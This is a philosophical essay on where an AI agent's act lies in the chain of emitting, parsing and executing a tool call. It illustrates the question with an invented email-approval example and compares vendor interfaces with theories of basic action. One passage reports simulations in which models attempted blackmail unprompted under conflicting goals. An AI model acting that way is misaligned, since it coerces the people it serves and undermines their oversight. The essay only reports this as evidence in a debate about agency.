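# Where an AI agent's act occurs: emitting, parsing and executing a tool call

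## From a model's output to an effect: the chain of steps and the question it raises

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks for people by repeatedly running a language model to determine what to do next. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. It outputs only tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so it cannot by itself send an email, delete a file or book a room. Engineers therefore describe to the model, in its input, a set of functions that other software can run. The model can then output a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and gives its arguments. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, reads the output, runs the function and returns the result.

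This division of labour leaves it unclear when the agent acts and which part of the system acts. The model finishes writing before any function runs, and the code that runs the function plays no part in selecting it. Philosophers of action have long asked, similarly, whether a person's act lies in the effort, the movement of the body, or what the movement brings about. In a person these usually follow one another so closely that the answer makes little practical difference, but in an AI agent they can be minutes or hours apart, and other people can intervene between them.

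The problem is hard to see in conversation, where a chatbot only produces text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that language models in purely conversational settings have no strong distinction between action and utterance. It suggests that software agents might have one, because they have more opportunities to do something that contradicts what they say. Tool calls introduce this distinction, but a tool call is still text when the model produces it.

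### One email, step by step

Suppose Maria, who runs a small theatre, asks an agent to accept a caterer's quote for a first-night supper. The harness offers the model one function, send_email, which takes a recipient, a subject and a body. The harness holds every outgoing message until Maria approves it. The clock times below are invented.

| Clock time | Step | What happens | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
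| 10:00:00 | Context | The harness passes on its instructions, the description of send_email and Maria's request | Harness |
| 10:00:01 | Internal state | The model computes a probability for each possible next token | Model |
| 10:00:02 to 10:00:05 | Emission | Tokens appear one at a time until the call is complete | Model |
| 10:00:05 | Parsing | The harness reads the tokens as a call to send_email with a recipient, a subject and a body | Harness |
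| 10:00:05 | Format check | The harness compares the arguments with the format declared for the function | Harness |
| 10:04:05 | Approval | Maria reads the draft and presses a button | Maria |
| 10:04:06 | Execution | The harness runs send_email, which passes the message to a mail server | Code outside the model |
| 10:04:07 | Result | The harness writes "message accepted" into the model's context | Harness |
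| 10:04:09 | Delivery | The message reaches the caterer's mailbox | Mail servers |

At 10:00:01 there is no call yet. The model has computed activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce, from its context, and has used them to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling rule then picks one. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, lists the usual rules: take the most probable token, sharpen or flatten the probabilities before drawing (a setting called temperature), or draw only from the few most probable tokens. The chosen token joins the context and the model computes again. Early on, the text could still become a question to Maria about the price, and even near the end the wording of the message could change. Experiments would have to determine whether the internal state has already fixed the call before the first token appears.

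Parsing turns the finished string into something that a program can use. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) puts this part of the chain into one line, which with shorter subscripts reads:

F(α) = R⁻¹(A(R(α)))

α is the part of the context that holds the call. R converts text into program values, such as an address and a message body. A is the program function, in this case send_email, and R⁻¹ converts what A returns back into text for the model's context. Read from the inside out, the line covers parsing, execution and write-back. Because it begins and ends with text, it doesn't cover the model's production of α or the caterer's mailbox.

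Maria's harness adds two steps between R and A. It checks the arguments against the declared format, which would stop a call with no recipient, and then it waits for her. During that four-minute wait, the model does no computing on her task. If the caterer withdrew the quote at 10:02, nothing would inform the model, and the draft would stay unchanged. The result returned at 10:04:07 shows only that a mail server accepted the message, which arrives two seconds later. The result would be the same if the message later bounced.

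The harness then runs the model on the longer context. This time the model writes to Maria that the quote is accepted, and the task ends because that text contains no call. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the same loop for robots, with exactly one call per turn because physical consequences are hard to predict. In its description, the model reads the context and picks the next action, and the harness executes the call. Engineers normally describe the loop this way, but the description leaves open whether the agent's act is the model's choice, the harness's execution, or neither.

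### Doing, happening, and doing one thing by doing another

The philosophy of action usually starts from a question of Wittgenstein's, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*: what remains of my raising my arm if I take away the fact that my arm goes up? If a tickle makes a sleeper's arm go up, the movement happens to the sleeper and is not something the sleeper does, even though the arm may move exactly as it would in a wave. Similarly, an email can leave Maria's account because she sent it or because the cat walked across the keyboard.

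People do most things by doing other things. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a man moves his arms to work a pump, pumps poisoned water by moving his arms, and poisons the people in a house by pumping the water. Maria's agent, if it does anything, accepts a quote by sending an email, sends the email by calling a function, and calls the function through a string of tokens. Philosophers call an action basic if the agent does not do it by doing something else, though they use "basic" in three senses.

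One event can also have several descriptions. In Donald Davidson's example, somebody flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Anscombe and Davidson would count a single action, intentional as turning on the light and unintentional as alerting the burglar. Alvin Goldman would count a separate action for each property, and other philosophers treat the smaller actions as parts of the larger. Similarly, the email accepts a quote and perhaps also, unknown to everyone in the theatre, deprives another customer of the caterer's last free evening.

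According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, philosophers now widely agree that how one counts actions has little bearing on other questions. With tool calls, though, it affects at least when an action happened. Suppose that producing the tokens and emailing the caterer are the same action. The agent finished producing the tokens at 10:00:05, so it had emailed the caterer four minutes before any email left. Anscombe's reply to such puzzles is that the sentence is odd but not false, like "he married his widow". Someone who accepts this may still ask what Maria was approving at 10:04.

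A different response treats actions as processes, which can speed up, slow down or stop before they are complete. Someone can be buttering toast but never have buttered it, if a scream makes him drop it partway through. On this view, producing tokens can be an early stage of emailing the caterer.

### Four places for the act, and two things that "the agent" can mean

On the emission view, the agent acts when the model produces the call's tokens, between 10:00:02 and 10:00:05. On the parsing view, the agent acts when the harness reads those tokens as a call to a particular function with particular arguments. On the execution view, the agent acts when code outside the model runs the function, at 10:04:06. On the extended view, the act is one process from emission to effect, which in Maria's case is complete at 10:04:09.

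The views differ most clearly if Maria refuses. The emission and parsing views then imply that the agent had already acted and that she blocked only the consequences. On the execution view, the agent had not yet emailed anyone, so she blocked only a prospective act. On the extended view, the agent was partway through something that it never finished.

Where the act occurs depends largely on whether "the agent" means the model alone or the model together with its harness. If it means the model alone, everything after 10:00:05 happens outside the agent. Davidson thought that people never do more than move their bodies, and that "the rest is up to nature"; for a bare model, the counterpart of moving one's body would be emitting tokens, and software would do the rest. Anyone who places the model's act later has to explain how it can consist in what another program does. If the agent is the model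 with its harness, emission is an event inside the agent, more like making up one's mind than like doing something. Apart from showing Maria a draft, the combined system affects nothing outside itself until 10:04:06, so the execution view starts to look more plausible. Maria and the mail servers are outside the agent on both readings.

One reason for the wider reading is that the interface around the model determines what the agent can do, how it specifies actions, which permissions apply and how results come back, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design. The survey also reports a case in which engineers redesigned a programming agent's interface, kept the same model, and got better performance. Abilities that people credit to the agent thus belong in part to the combination of model and interface. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming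 Agency*, write that tools define the "bodies" and environments of agents of this kind. They also doubt that the narrower reading picks out a definite thing, because a language model involves an input, the operations that transform it, and hardware that is indifferent to both, and it is hard to say which of these would be the agent.

Some engineers nevertheless separate the model's output sharply from the action. *Never the Number* (2026), which concerns systems whose answers people take as fact, says that a component that can fabricate may influence which action a system proposes but never which action it executes, because a later, correct figure can contradict a wrong one, whereas an executed action has already happened. In these terms, the model's output at 10:00:05 is a proposal and the action comes later, which fits the execution view. But the rule is about what designers ought to permit.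 Many harnesses run a call as soon as they have parsed it, and the rule does not settle whether the model's output in those systems is only a proposal.

### Whether anything in the chain is an act

All four views assume that there is an act to locate. Many people think there is none. On their account, the chain from 10:00:00 to 10:04:09 is a series of events, some of them very complicated, in which only Maria acts.

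According to the causal theory of action, the most widely held theory, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The theory's modern form goes back to Davidson. For example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that the barber will give him one. His desire and belief make sense of the trip and cause it. Later philosophers added intentions, arguing that a desire, unlike an intention, does not settle what one will do. For the call by Maria's agent to be an intentional action, the theory would require something like a desire to do as she asked, a belief that sending this email does it, probably an intention to send it, and a causal path from those states to the call.

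The phrase "in the right way" is needed because mental states can cause an event without making it an intentional act. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope. The wish unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His mental states caused the fall, but he did not let go intentionally. A similar case can arise in a harness if a model writes a note to Maria that includes the exact call it advises against, and a poorly written parser runs that call. Something in the model caused the email, but hardly anyone would say that the model sent it.

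Philosophers do not agree on what makes a causal path the right one. Harry Frankfurt influentially proposed that in action the agent guides the movement as it happens. If he is right, the timing supports the emission view for a bare model, since each token shapes the next until 10:00:05 and the model has no control afterwards. A harness that can still cancel the message at 10:04:05 keeps some control for longer, which supports the later views if the harness is part of the agent.

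The first question is whether the system has mental states at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no obvious obstacle to artificial agents if ascribing mental states is justified whenever it predicts behaviour well, but if the ascription requires the right internal representations, it is far from obvious whether artificial agents are possible.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model is not an agent. On the account of agency they adopt, an agent must produce and maintain itself as an individual, have norms that arise from its own need to keep going, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. In their view, a language model fails the first because people build and maintain it, and the second because training imposes a standard from outside and nothing is at stake for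 the model. It comes somewhat closer to meeting the third, particularly when engineers let it use tools and take its own output as input. They therefore call what a model does an "operation", a sequence of events that outsiders interpret by its end state, and reserve "action" for what an agent defines from within.

They concede that a rival school, which defines the mind by how it processes representations, can "comfortably" call these systems agents. Their verdict is therefore only as strong as the case for tying agency to self-maintenance, which the causal theory does not require. On the causal theory, Larry's trip to the barber is an action because of what caused it, regardless of whether Larry maintains himself.

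Dropping the biological requirement does not by itself make an AI system an agent, however. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set aside both life and consciousness and define agents as systems that things can be up to. A cat, for example, can decide whether to push a glass off the table but not whether to shed hair. What is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, its repertoire of possible behaviour and its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They conclude that current models, meaning those of 2024, are "not agents yet", and propose joining a model to an architecture that gives it a past of its own and to modules that let it run experiments. Because this proposal relies on added components, the thing that acts would be the model with its harness rather than the bare model.

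A simpler objection is that the goal is not the system's own. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that agency requires one's own intention and a moment of conscious decision, whereas AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and any randomness comes from settings that developers chose. Maria did supply the goal, since she wanted the quote accepted. But a human assistant who sends the same email on Maria's instructions also takes the goal from her, and nobody doubts that the assistant sent it. The sceptic has to add that the human assistant made the goal her own and could have declined, and that claim needs an argument. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, accept that people mostly set the goals of present systems. They treat agency as a matter of degree along seven capacities, including representing one's surroundings, planning, learning and autonomy, and on their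 scale even a robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency.

Keshet's objection concerns a different step, the sampling of a token. He argues that drawing from a probability distribution introduces chance, and chance is not authorship. He adds that a model's words, like the reading on a thermometer, are about something only because people interpret them that way. The point about chance is fair but limited, because a model that always takes its most probable token involves no draw and raises the same question. His main conclusion is that models cannot bear moral responsibility, which requires owning one's commitments. Someone could grant that and still hold that a model acts, much as a cat stalks a bird without being answerable for it. The claim about meaning is a more basic challenge, since beliefs and desires that are about nothing could not play their part in the causal theory. *Anthropomorphism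 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. Even if a model's words do refer to things in the world, as one theory of language implies, it does not follow that the model means anything by them. The address in Maria's email would refer to the caterer whether or not the model meant anything by it.

Other writers either ask for less than real mental states or claim that AI systems have them. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, counts a system as an agent to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour, across many settings, as if it had beliefs and goals. He finds the evidence on current models mixed, since irrelevant features of the prompt sometimes change what they do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that if the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as an intentional agent, we have good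 reason to think it is one. He points out that humans too consist of mindless parts. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of philosophical accounts of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both, though it allows that a theory tying mental states closely to human psychology may not imply this. Part of its case rests on stored sentences that serve as the system's beliefs and goals. These may be stored in the harness, so this argument too favours the wider reading of "agent".

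*How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability, makes the strongest claim, that AI agents already promote their own goals through their own decisions. It cites simulations with conflicting goals in which models attempted blackmail without being asked. These results do not show that beliefs and desires caused the behaviour, rather than patterns that resemble them, which is the point in dispute.

We can ask where an AI agent's act occurs without first settling whether the agent acts at all. Experimenters already work this way: *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses "belief" and "commitment" as operational descriptions of measured behaviour and internal representations. The arguments from here on concern where the act is, if the chain contains one. A sceptic can read "act" as what Barandiaran and Almendros call a task, which counts as an operation when a machine carries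 it out and as an action when a person does. The sceptic must still say whether Maria's agent had carried out the task by 10:00:05 or only by 10:04:06.

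## Where developers' interfaces draw the line between model and code

Developers who connect a model to tools must decide what the model should output, how other software can tell that a call is complete, which program reads the call, which one runs the function and what goes back to the model. They record these decisions in specifications, documentation and code.

Seven designs cover most of what developers have built since 2022. They overlap, and one agent can use several of them in a single task. The table shows how each would handle Maria's email.

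| Design | What the model emits | What marks the call as finished | Who parses | Who executes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | A line of text in an agreed pattern | A stop string that the harness sets | Harness | Harness | Text added to the context |
| Native function calling | A function name and arguments | An event or stop reason from the provider | Provider, then application | Application | A result with the call's identifier |
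| Chat template | A message addressed to send_email | A special token | Software that serves the model | Application | A message from the tool |
| Model Context Protocol | Whatever the harness's own format requires | Left to the harness | Harness | A separate tool server | A result, by way of the harness |
| Provider-run tools | A function name and arguments | A marker internal to the provider | Provider | Provider | A result, before the application sees anything |
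| Model-written programs | Source code that contains the call | The running program reaches the call | Provider | Provider runs the program, application runs send_email | The program's final output |
| Mouse and keyboard | A series of clicks and keystrokes | A stop reason from the provider | Provider, then application | Application | Screenshots |

### From pattern matching to structured calls

The free-text design is best known from ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and written actions. A harness in this style instructs the model to write a line such as "Action: send_email", followed by the address and the message. The harness then searches the output for a pattern its author chose, typically with a regular expression, a compact notation for describing strings. Any text that matches the pattern counts as a call, even if the model was only describing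 one. The harness also has to stop the model, usually when the label for a tool's result appears, because the model might otherwise invent the result.

Developers have kept ReAct's loop but largely replaced its format. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* reports that most agents still follow the loop, and that the code for ReAct and a supposedly very different agent differed only marginally when both were rebuilt in one framework. In *How tool use works*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells developers that if they are writing a regular expression to extract a decision from a model's output, that decision should have been a tool call.

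With native function calling, which providers introduced from 2023, the model is trained on the format. Under OpenAI's *Function calling*, a developer describes send_email in a schema, a formal list of the arguments and their types. OpenAI's software inserts the description into the model's instructions in a syntax the model has been trained on. The reply then contains an item with the function's name, its arguments and an identifier. If the application receives the reply piece by piece, a separate event marks when the arguments are complete. The application must run the function and return the result under the same identifier.

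OpenAI's software does part of the parsing by turning the tokens into an item, but the arguments inside it are still a string, which the application decodes. Anthropic delivers the arguments as an object that already matches the schema, according to its *Handle tool calls*. The provider's machines therefore do part of the work that the parsing view attributes to "the harness", and how much they do depends on the provider.

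Code can also shape the output while the model is still generating it. When a tool's input must follow a developer's grammar, OpenAI uses software outside the model to limit which tokens can come next. A developer can also force the model to call one named function. With that setting, Maria's agent could not have asked her about the price instead of drafting the email, but the model would still have supplied the address and the wording.

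Below the interface that applications see, a model still produces a single stream of tokens. A chat template defines how to divide that stream into messages, using special tokens, which are single vocabulary items that serve only as markers. OpenAI has published harmony, the template for its openly available gpt-oss models. In this template, the model would name send_email as the recipient in a message's header, write the arguments and end with a special token. OpenAI defines this token as showing that the model "wants to call a tool", and the software running the model should stop generating when it appears. The result returns in a message with the function as its author.

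The templates differ in how early a token shows that a call is coming. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, the first token generated is a marker that opens the call. Software can therefore detect a call before the model has generated any address or wording. The template also affects whether the model calls a tool at all. When Gong and colleagues removed the part of the prompt that describes the call format, the model they tested almost stopped calling tools.

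The program that reads the model's output stream may be more lenient than the template. The *harmony tool parser* in vllm-mlx, a program for serving models, uses a regular expression that accepts any of five special tokens, or the end of the text, as the end of a block. It could therefore read a block as a tool call even if the model never produced the proper closing token. Anthropic warns application developers against this kind of pattern matching, but here the software that serves the model does it.

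### A standard between the harness and the tools

The functions an agent uses often belong to someone else's software. The Model Context Protocol is a shared standard for messages between a harness, which the protocol calls the client, and the servers that offer tools. Its July 2026 revision does not prescribe what the model emits (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The model selects a tool, and the client sends the server a tools/call message with the tool's name and arguments. The server, which must check the inputs, runs the function and returns the result with a flag that shows whether an error occurred.

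The protocol's designers recommend that a person should always be able to deny a call, and that clients should show the inputs to the user before contacting the server. Maria would therefore approve or deny the call after the model selects the tool and before the client sends the tools/call message. If she refused, the mail server would receive nothing, and its logs would contain no record of the call.

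The July revision also lets a server respond to a call by asking for more information. The client later repeats the call under a different identifier, with the answer attached. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that servers had commonly kept a process paused while a person decided how to answer. Now the server closes its response, and any copy of the server can complete the call. If the mail service asked Maria to confirm the address, a single call from the model would produce two tools/call messages, so the number of messages is not a reliable count of the agent's actions.

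### Calls that the application never runs, and calls that the model never writes

Anthropic divides its tools by where the code runs. For web search, web fetching, code execution and a tool that finds other tools, the code runs on Anthropic's servers. The servers feed each result back to the model and may repeat this loop several times before sending the application all the calls and results together. However, the loop stops if it reaches an iteration limit, and if the model calls one of these tools alongside one of the application's own, Anthropic's tool doesn't run until the application has returned the result of its tool.

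If a provider ran send_email on its own servers, the harness would ordinarily not see the call until the email had been sent. Nobody at Maria's theatre could approve the call beforehand, so any approval step would have to be on the provider's side.

In another design, the model writes a program, and the program makes the calls. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether twenty employees have kept to their budgets. One script makes all twenty lookups without going back to the model after each one. The script runs in an isolated environment, pauses whenever it calls one of the application's functions, and continues when the application sends the result. Intermediate results go to the script, and only its final output, the list of people who overspent, reaches the model. Each call has a "caller" field, which records whether it came directly from the model or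 from a particular run of code.

Suppose Maria asks the agent to email thirty suppliers listed in a spreadsheet. The model could write a loop that reads each address and calls send_email. It would finish emitting before the script read the first address, and the addresses might never enter its context. The running script would make the thirty calls to Maria's harness, so they would not be tool calls in the strict sense of structured model output. Anyone who holds the emission view has to say whether the model emailed thirty suppliers by writing the loop or performed a single act.

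Maria's four-minute delay would also cause trouble here, because Anthropic's scripts stop waiting for a result after about four minutes and raise an error. Anthropic notes that the model then typically retries the call. If the harness still sent the first message when Maria approved it, the caterer could receive two acceptances.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* divides the work the same way, with the JavaScript running on OpenAI's machines and the functions running in the application. OpenAI still advises direct calls by default for actions that change data or need approval, to "preserve a clear authorization boundary". That advice concerns permission, but it also fits the problem with the thirty suppliers, because it is easier to say what someone approved when the model has written out each call in full.

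Agents can also operate software through the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Tool reference* entry for these tools gives every such action its own call, and the application runs several calls from one turn in order. An agent that used Maria's ordinary mail program would click on the address field, type, and eventually click on Send. No call would be named send_email or have a recipient field. The harness would parse a click at some position on the screen, so to hold outgoing mail for approval it would have to work out which click sends it. On the parsing view, the agent has then clicked, but more argument is needed to show that it has emailed anyone.

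### Two formal definitions of an action

*Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs* omits these message formats to let researchers compare agents without dealing with engineering details. It defines an agent action as an interface made of a program function, a text description of it, and converters between text and program values. The formula from the previous section, F(α) = R⁻¹(A(R(α))), combines these, where F is the whole action.

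In Maria's case, α is the text of the call, R parses it, A is send_email, and R⁻¹ turns the result back into text. In a second equation, the harness appends F(α) to the existing context.

The paper represents the model's contribution separately, as a function S that takes a context and returns the agent's response. In Maria's case, α is part of what S returns. Taken literally, the definition therefore has the "agent action" begin after the model has finished. But the definition was not meant to settle when an action begins, since the paper introduces actions as interfaces for models to use, and using an interface could well begin when the model emits the call.

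The formula describes native function calling well. It fits model-written programs badly because the running code supplies α and receives the result, so the harness adds nothing to the model's context until the whole program ends. With mouse and keyboard control, A is a single click, so sending the email is no longer one action as the formula defines it.

A survey by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, puts the word "action" on the other side of the boundary:

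Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ)

Here t numbers the steps of the task and Aₜ is the action at step t, so A no longer stands for a program function. Zₜ is the model's reasoning, Mₜ is the agent's memory, and π is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action given Zₜ and Mₜ. The sign ~ means that the agent draws the action from those probabilities. The environment then reacts by moving to a new state and returning feedback. On this definition, the action in Maria's case is complete by 10:00:05, and the mail server's work is part of the environment's reaction.

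This agrees with the emission view, but only because the survey uses a kind of mathematical decision-making model that defines an action as whatever the policy outputs. Arunkumar and colleagues depart from that definition in their prose when they describe models that can "execute actions such as modifying files". Neither usage is evidence for a view about acts, although each shows that engineers can build a workable theory whether "action" means the model's output or what happens when it is executed.

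### Request, intent or action

Developers' ordinary wording varies just as much. Anthropic draws the sharpest line, writing that the model "never runs anything on its own" and "emits a structured request". It adds that the model can describe sending an email, "but only a tool can perform" it. Yet on the same page Anthropic also writes that Claude "calls" tools, and in *Tool use with Claude* it writes that Claude "runs the search" on Anthropic's servers. In the documentation on programmatic calling, Claude writes a script and then "runs this code".

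OpenAI's wording also varies. In its guide to function calling, OpenAI refers to "actions suggested by the model", calls a tool call a special kind of response, and tells developers that when the model calls a function, "you must execute it". In the guide's sample reply, the model receives the results and tells the user "I've sent that email to Bob". In OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, a model "wants to call" a tool, while in its *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, models "perform tool calls" during their reasoning.

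In the Model Context Protocol, language models "invoke" tools, but the protocol's diagram shows invocation in the exchange between client and server, after the model has selected a tool. Triton AI's *Tool calling*, documentation from the University of California, San Diego, is more careful. It says that the model "requests" functions and warns developers that "The model does not authorize an action".

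Some of this variation is harmless. Programmers say that one piece of code "calls" another when it starts it, without implying that the caller does the work inside the function. A model can call send_email in that sense without running it. "Runs the search" is harder to reconcile with "never runs anything", because both are about running. The wording most likely depends on what the reader has to do. When developers have to write the code that executes a call, the documentation stresses that the model only requests it. When the provider executes the call, developers have no such code to write, and the company's writers use the model's name for the whole service. In the sample reply about Bob, the reader is an end user who cares only whether the email went out.

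These documents are good evidence of how developers have assigned responsibility for each step. OpenAI tells developers that their application should check the arguments and permissions for each call, even when a program on OpenAI's servers made the call. The Model Context Protocol also requires servers to check inputs. If send_email sent a message to the wrong caterer because nobody compared the address with Maria's contacts, these rules would help to show who should have checked it. They would also show that the model's provider had never agreed to deliver the message.

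Developers' interfaces and documentation cannot show where the agent's act occurs, because a company can change either its description of a call or which side runs the call without changing the other. In late 2025, Anthropic described the stop reason that accompanies a call as "signaling Claude's intent". Anthropic now uses the phrase "structured request", but the application still receives the same stop reason and runs the function. When a developer replaces a home-made search function with Anthropic's own, execution moves from one company's computers to another's and the documentation's verb changes from "requests" to "runs", although the model may emit much the same query. Whether a call is a request in the sense in which one person asks another for something depends on the relationship between the model and the code that runs the call, which a manual's choice of verb does not settle.

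## Which step is the agent's basic action

Developers' manuals don't settle which step is the agent's act. Another way to look for it is to start with the accepted quote and ask by doing what the agent accepted it, then ask the same about each answer until there are no more answers. The last action reached is a basic action. The agent seems to act at that point, and whatever follows seems to be a result. Philosophers disagree about which actions are basic, and some deny that any are.

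### Why the chain has to end

The philosopher Arthur Danto made the idea of a basic action prominent in the 1960s. When someone moves a stone by pushing it, the pushing is also an action, and it causes the stone to move. If every action had to be caused by another action in this way, nobody could ever start. So there must be some things that people do without doing something else to cause them.

Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, restates this regress argument in terms of knowing how. A bartender may know that one makes a Gibson by mixing a Martini and adding a cocktail onion. She can use that knowledge only if she also knows how to mix a Martini, which may in turn depend on knowing how to do something else. Even an infinite supply of such knowledge would not help, because she could use each piece only if she could already use another. So at some point she must know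 how to do something directly.

The model's context contains a recipe of this kind: to email someone, call send_email with an address, a subject and a body. A model that cannot produce a call has no use for it. If the model produces calls by following a further recipe, such as an instruction that spells out the format, it must still be able to write the line that the instruction describes. Sooner or later it has to produce output without a recipe. (A reader who doubts that models know anything can substitute "information that the system uses".)

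The argument shows that the chain ends but not where. Danto himself remarked that basic actions are "specified by logical erasure", meaning that we learn only what they are not. He and Davidson put bodily movements at the end of the chain. Others add skills such as tying a shoelace or playing a C major scale, which a practised person does without working out how. Most parties agree that which actions are basic differs between agents and changes as they learn. For a language model, the candidates are single tokens and whole tool calls, and training could change whether a call is basic.

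### The claim that an agent only emits tokens

Davidson's claim that we never do more than move our bodies rests on his view that one event can have several descriptions, such as "flipping a switch" and "alerting a burglar". An action's consequences supply further descriptions of it, which Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For Davidson, all these descriptions refer to a bodily movement. Someone who moves a finger to turn on a light does turn it on, but this isn't a second action after the movement.

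The same reasoning supports the emission view. The model's output at 10:00:05 can be described as a string of tokens, a call to send_email, an email to the caterer or an acceptance of a quote. If these all describe one event, the production of tokens, then the agent never does more than emit tokens, and parsing, approval and delivery only add new descriptions of what it did. Pietroski (1998), in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, defends the human version by pointing out that a thrown stone would follow the same path if the thrower ceased to exist once it left his hand. Everything after that moment is an effect of his action, just as everything after the model's last token is an effect of the model's action.

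The reasoning does not obviously stop at tokens. Someone could say that the model only computes probabilities, and that the rest is up to the sampler, the code that draws a token from them. Pietroski faces a similar question about how far back a person's own contribution lies, and he moves the action inward to a trying that causes the bodily motion. The defender of the emission view has a reason to stop at the token. At 10:00:01 the model also gives some probability to a question about the price, so it has not yet done anything definite. A drawn token is definite, and it enters the context and affects everything that follows.

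A more serious difficulty is that what follows the last token may depend on a person's decision as well as on nature. A thrown stone lands without anyone's approval. In discussing John Wilkes Booth's killing of Abraham Lincoln, Pietroski explicitly assumes that Lincoln died of his wound in the normal way, without help from a malevolent doctor. The corresponding assumption fails when Maria has to approve the call, because she might refuse. The parallel with Davidson is close when a harness runs every call automatically and weaker when a person decides whether to run it.

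The claim also covers at most the cases in which the agent does something positive. Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, observes that people intentionally do many things, such as refraining from a chocolate or letting the telephone ring, without any event that is their doing them. Someone who wants revenge on a producer can spoil the show by drugging the star or by failing to turn up, and the same motive explains both. Suppose Maria sets a price limit, the quote exceeds it, and the agent tells her so and does not email the caterer. Not emailing can't be the same event as writing those words to Maria, because the agent would still not have emailed if it had written something else.

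### Three senses of "basic"

An action is causally basic if the agent doesn't bring it about by doing something else that causes it. In Danto's example of moving a stone by pushing it, the pushing is basic in this sense, but moving the stone is not.

An action is basic in the know-how sense if the agent can do it without relying on the knowledge that one does it by doing something else. Baier (1972), in *Ways and Means*, attributes a definition of this kind to Alvin Goldman and rejects it. She wanted a test that would pick out a more interesting class of actions than bodily movements.

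An action is teleologically basic if the agent takes no other action as a means to it. Small uses "basic" in this sense, which is also the one at issue in the dispute about whether there are any basic actions.

The table applies the three senses on the assumption that the agent is the model alone.

| Sense | One token | The whole call | The sent email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Basic | Basic | Not basic |
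| Know-how | Too small to be something the model knows how to do, with some exceptions | Basic if the model produces the format directly, not if it follows a written recipe | Not basic |
| Teleological | Basic if the token is an intentional action at all | Basic unless the model produces its parts as means to the whole | Not basic |

Emitting a token is basic in the causal sense because what precedes it is computation, which relates to emission roughly as firing neurons relate to a moving arm. Emitting the whole call is basic too, since the tokens make up the call rather than cause it, just as letters make up a word. Each token also helps to cause the next one by entering the context, but we wouldn't say that the model writes the subject line *by* writing the address, so this isn't the relation Danto had in mind. Sending the email is clearly not basic, since the call causes the email to go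 out.

The know-how sense favours the whole call. A person who can type doesn't consult any knowledge of finger positions, and may have lost it. Similarly, a model trained on a provider's calling format may produce a call without applying a rule about how calls look. A model in a free-text harness has to follow written instructions about the format, which is closer to the bartender using a recipe. These cases are hard to separate, because Gong and colleagues found that a model nearly stopped calling tools when the format description was removed from its prompt. Even trained models might use the description as a recipe, or it might cue an ability they already have. Producing a fragment of the caterer's address is hardly something that a model knows how to do. A special token that opens a call is a better candidate for a basic action, because it has a function of its own.

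In all three senses, sending an email is not a basic action for the model. This supports the emission view less than it may seem, because people also perform non-basic actions, as Maria does when she turns on the lights in her theatre. The result also no longer holds in all three senses if the agent is the model together with its harness. Emission is then internal to the agent, so running the function could be basic in the causal sense, which would support the execution view.

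### Endless division, and whether tokens stop it

Michael Thompson argues against basic actions with the example of a man pushing a stone along a path. When the man sets off, it is as true that he is pushing the stone to the halfway point as that he is pushing it to the end. If a curtain hid the second half of the path and somebody asked why he was pushing the stone to the middle, he could answer that he was pushing it to the end. It seems to follow that he pushes it to the middle intentionally and for the sake of the whole. The same reasoning applies to the quarter point, the eighth, and so on without limit, and also to raising an arm. Every action would then contain a shorter one that serves as a means to it, so none would be basic.

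Douglas Lavin, in *Must There Be Basic Action?* (2012), draws a stronger conclusion. He holds that the seemingly innocent idea of basic action is tied to a widespread picture of bodily action, and that the causal theory of action depends on this picture. According to Small, Lavin thinks an action that contained no means and ends would not be an action.

Kieran Setiya replies that the man does not care whether the stone passes through that point. Its passing through is a foreseen consequence of what he intends, not a means to it. Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, replies that an arbitrary stretch of pushing is not a separate action. The man needs to be able to push and to keep track of where he is heading. He could push the stone through a place that he would have had to look for if told to push it there.

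Small is not convinced by the appeal to indifference. If someone waits for a bus from 12:00 to 12:07, he has waited until 12:02 along the way. The stone could have gone slightly to one side of the halfway point, but he could not have waited until 12:07 without waiting through 12:02. The argument therefore seems to need only that actions take time.

Thompson's argument needs every part of an action to have a smaller part of the same kind, and tokens appear to limit that division. Suppose a model produces a sixty-token call to send_email in three seconds. The shortest initial part of the call is its first token, because the model can't produce half a token. Small's version of the argument, which is in terms of time, might still apply, because each token takes about a twentieth of a second. But while any part of a wait is itself a wait, half the computation of a token is not a shorter emission.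 The model's layers run in turn, and no token exists until the sampler picks one.

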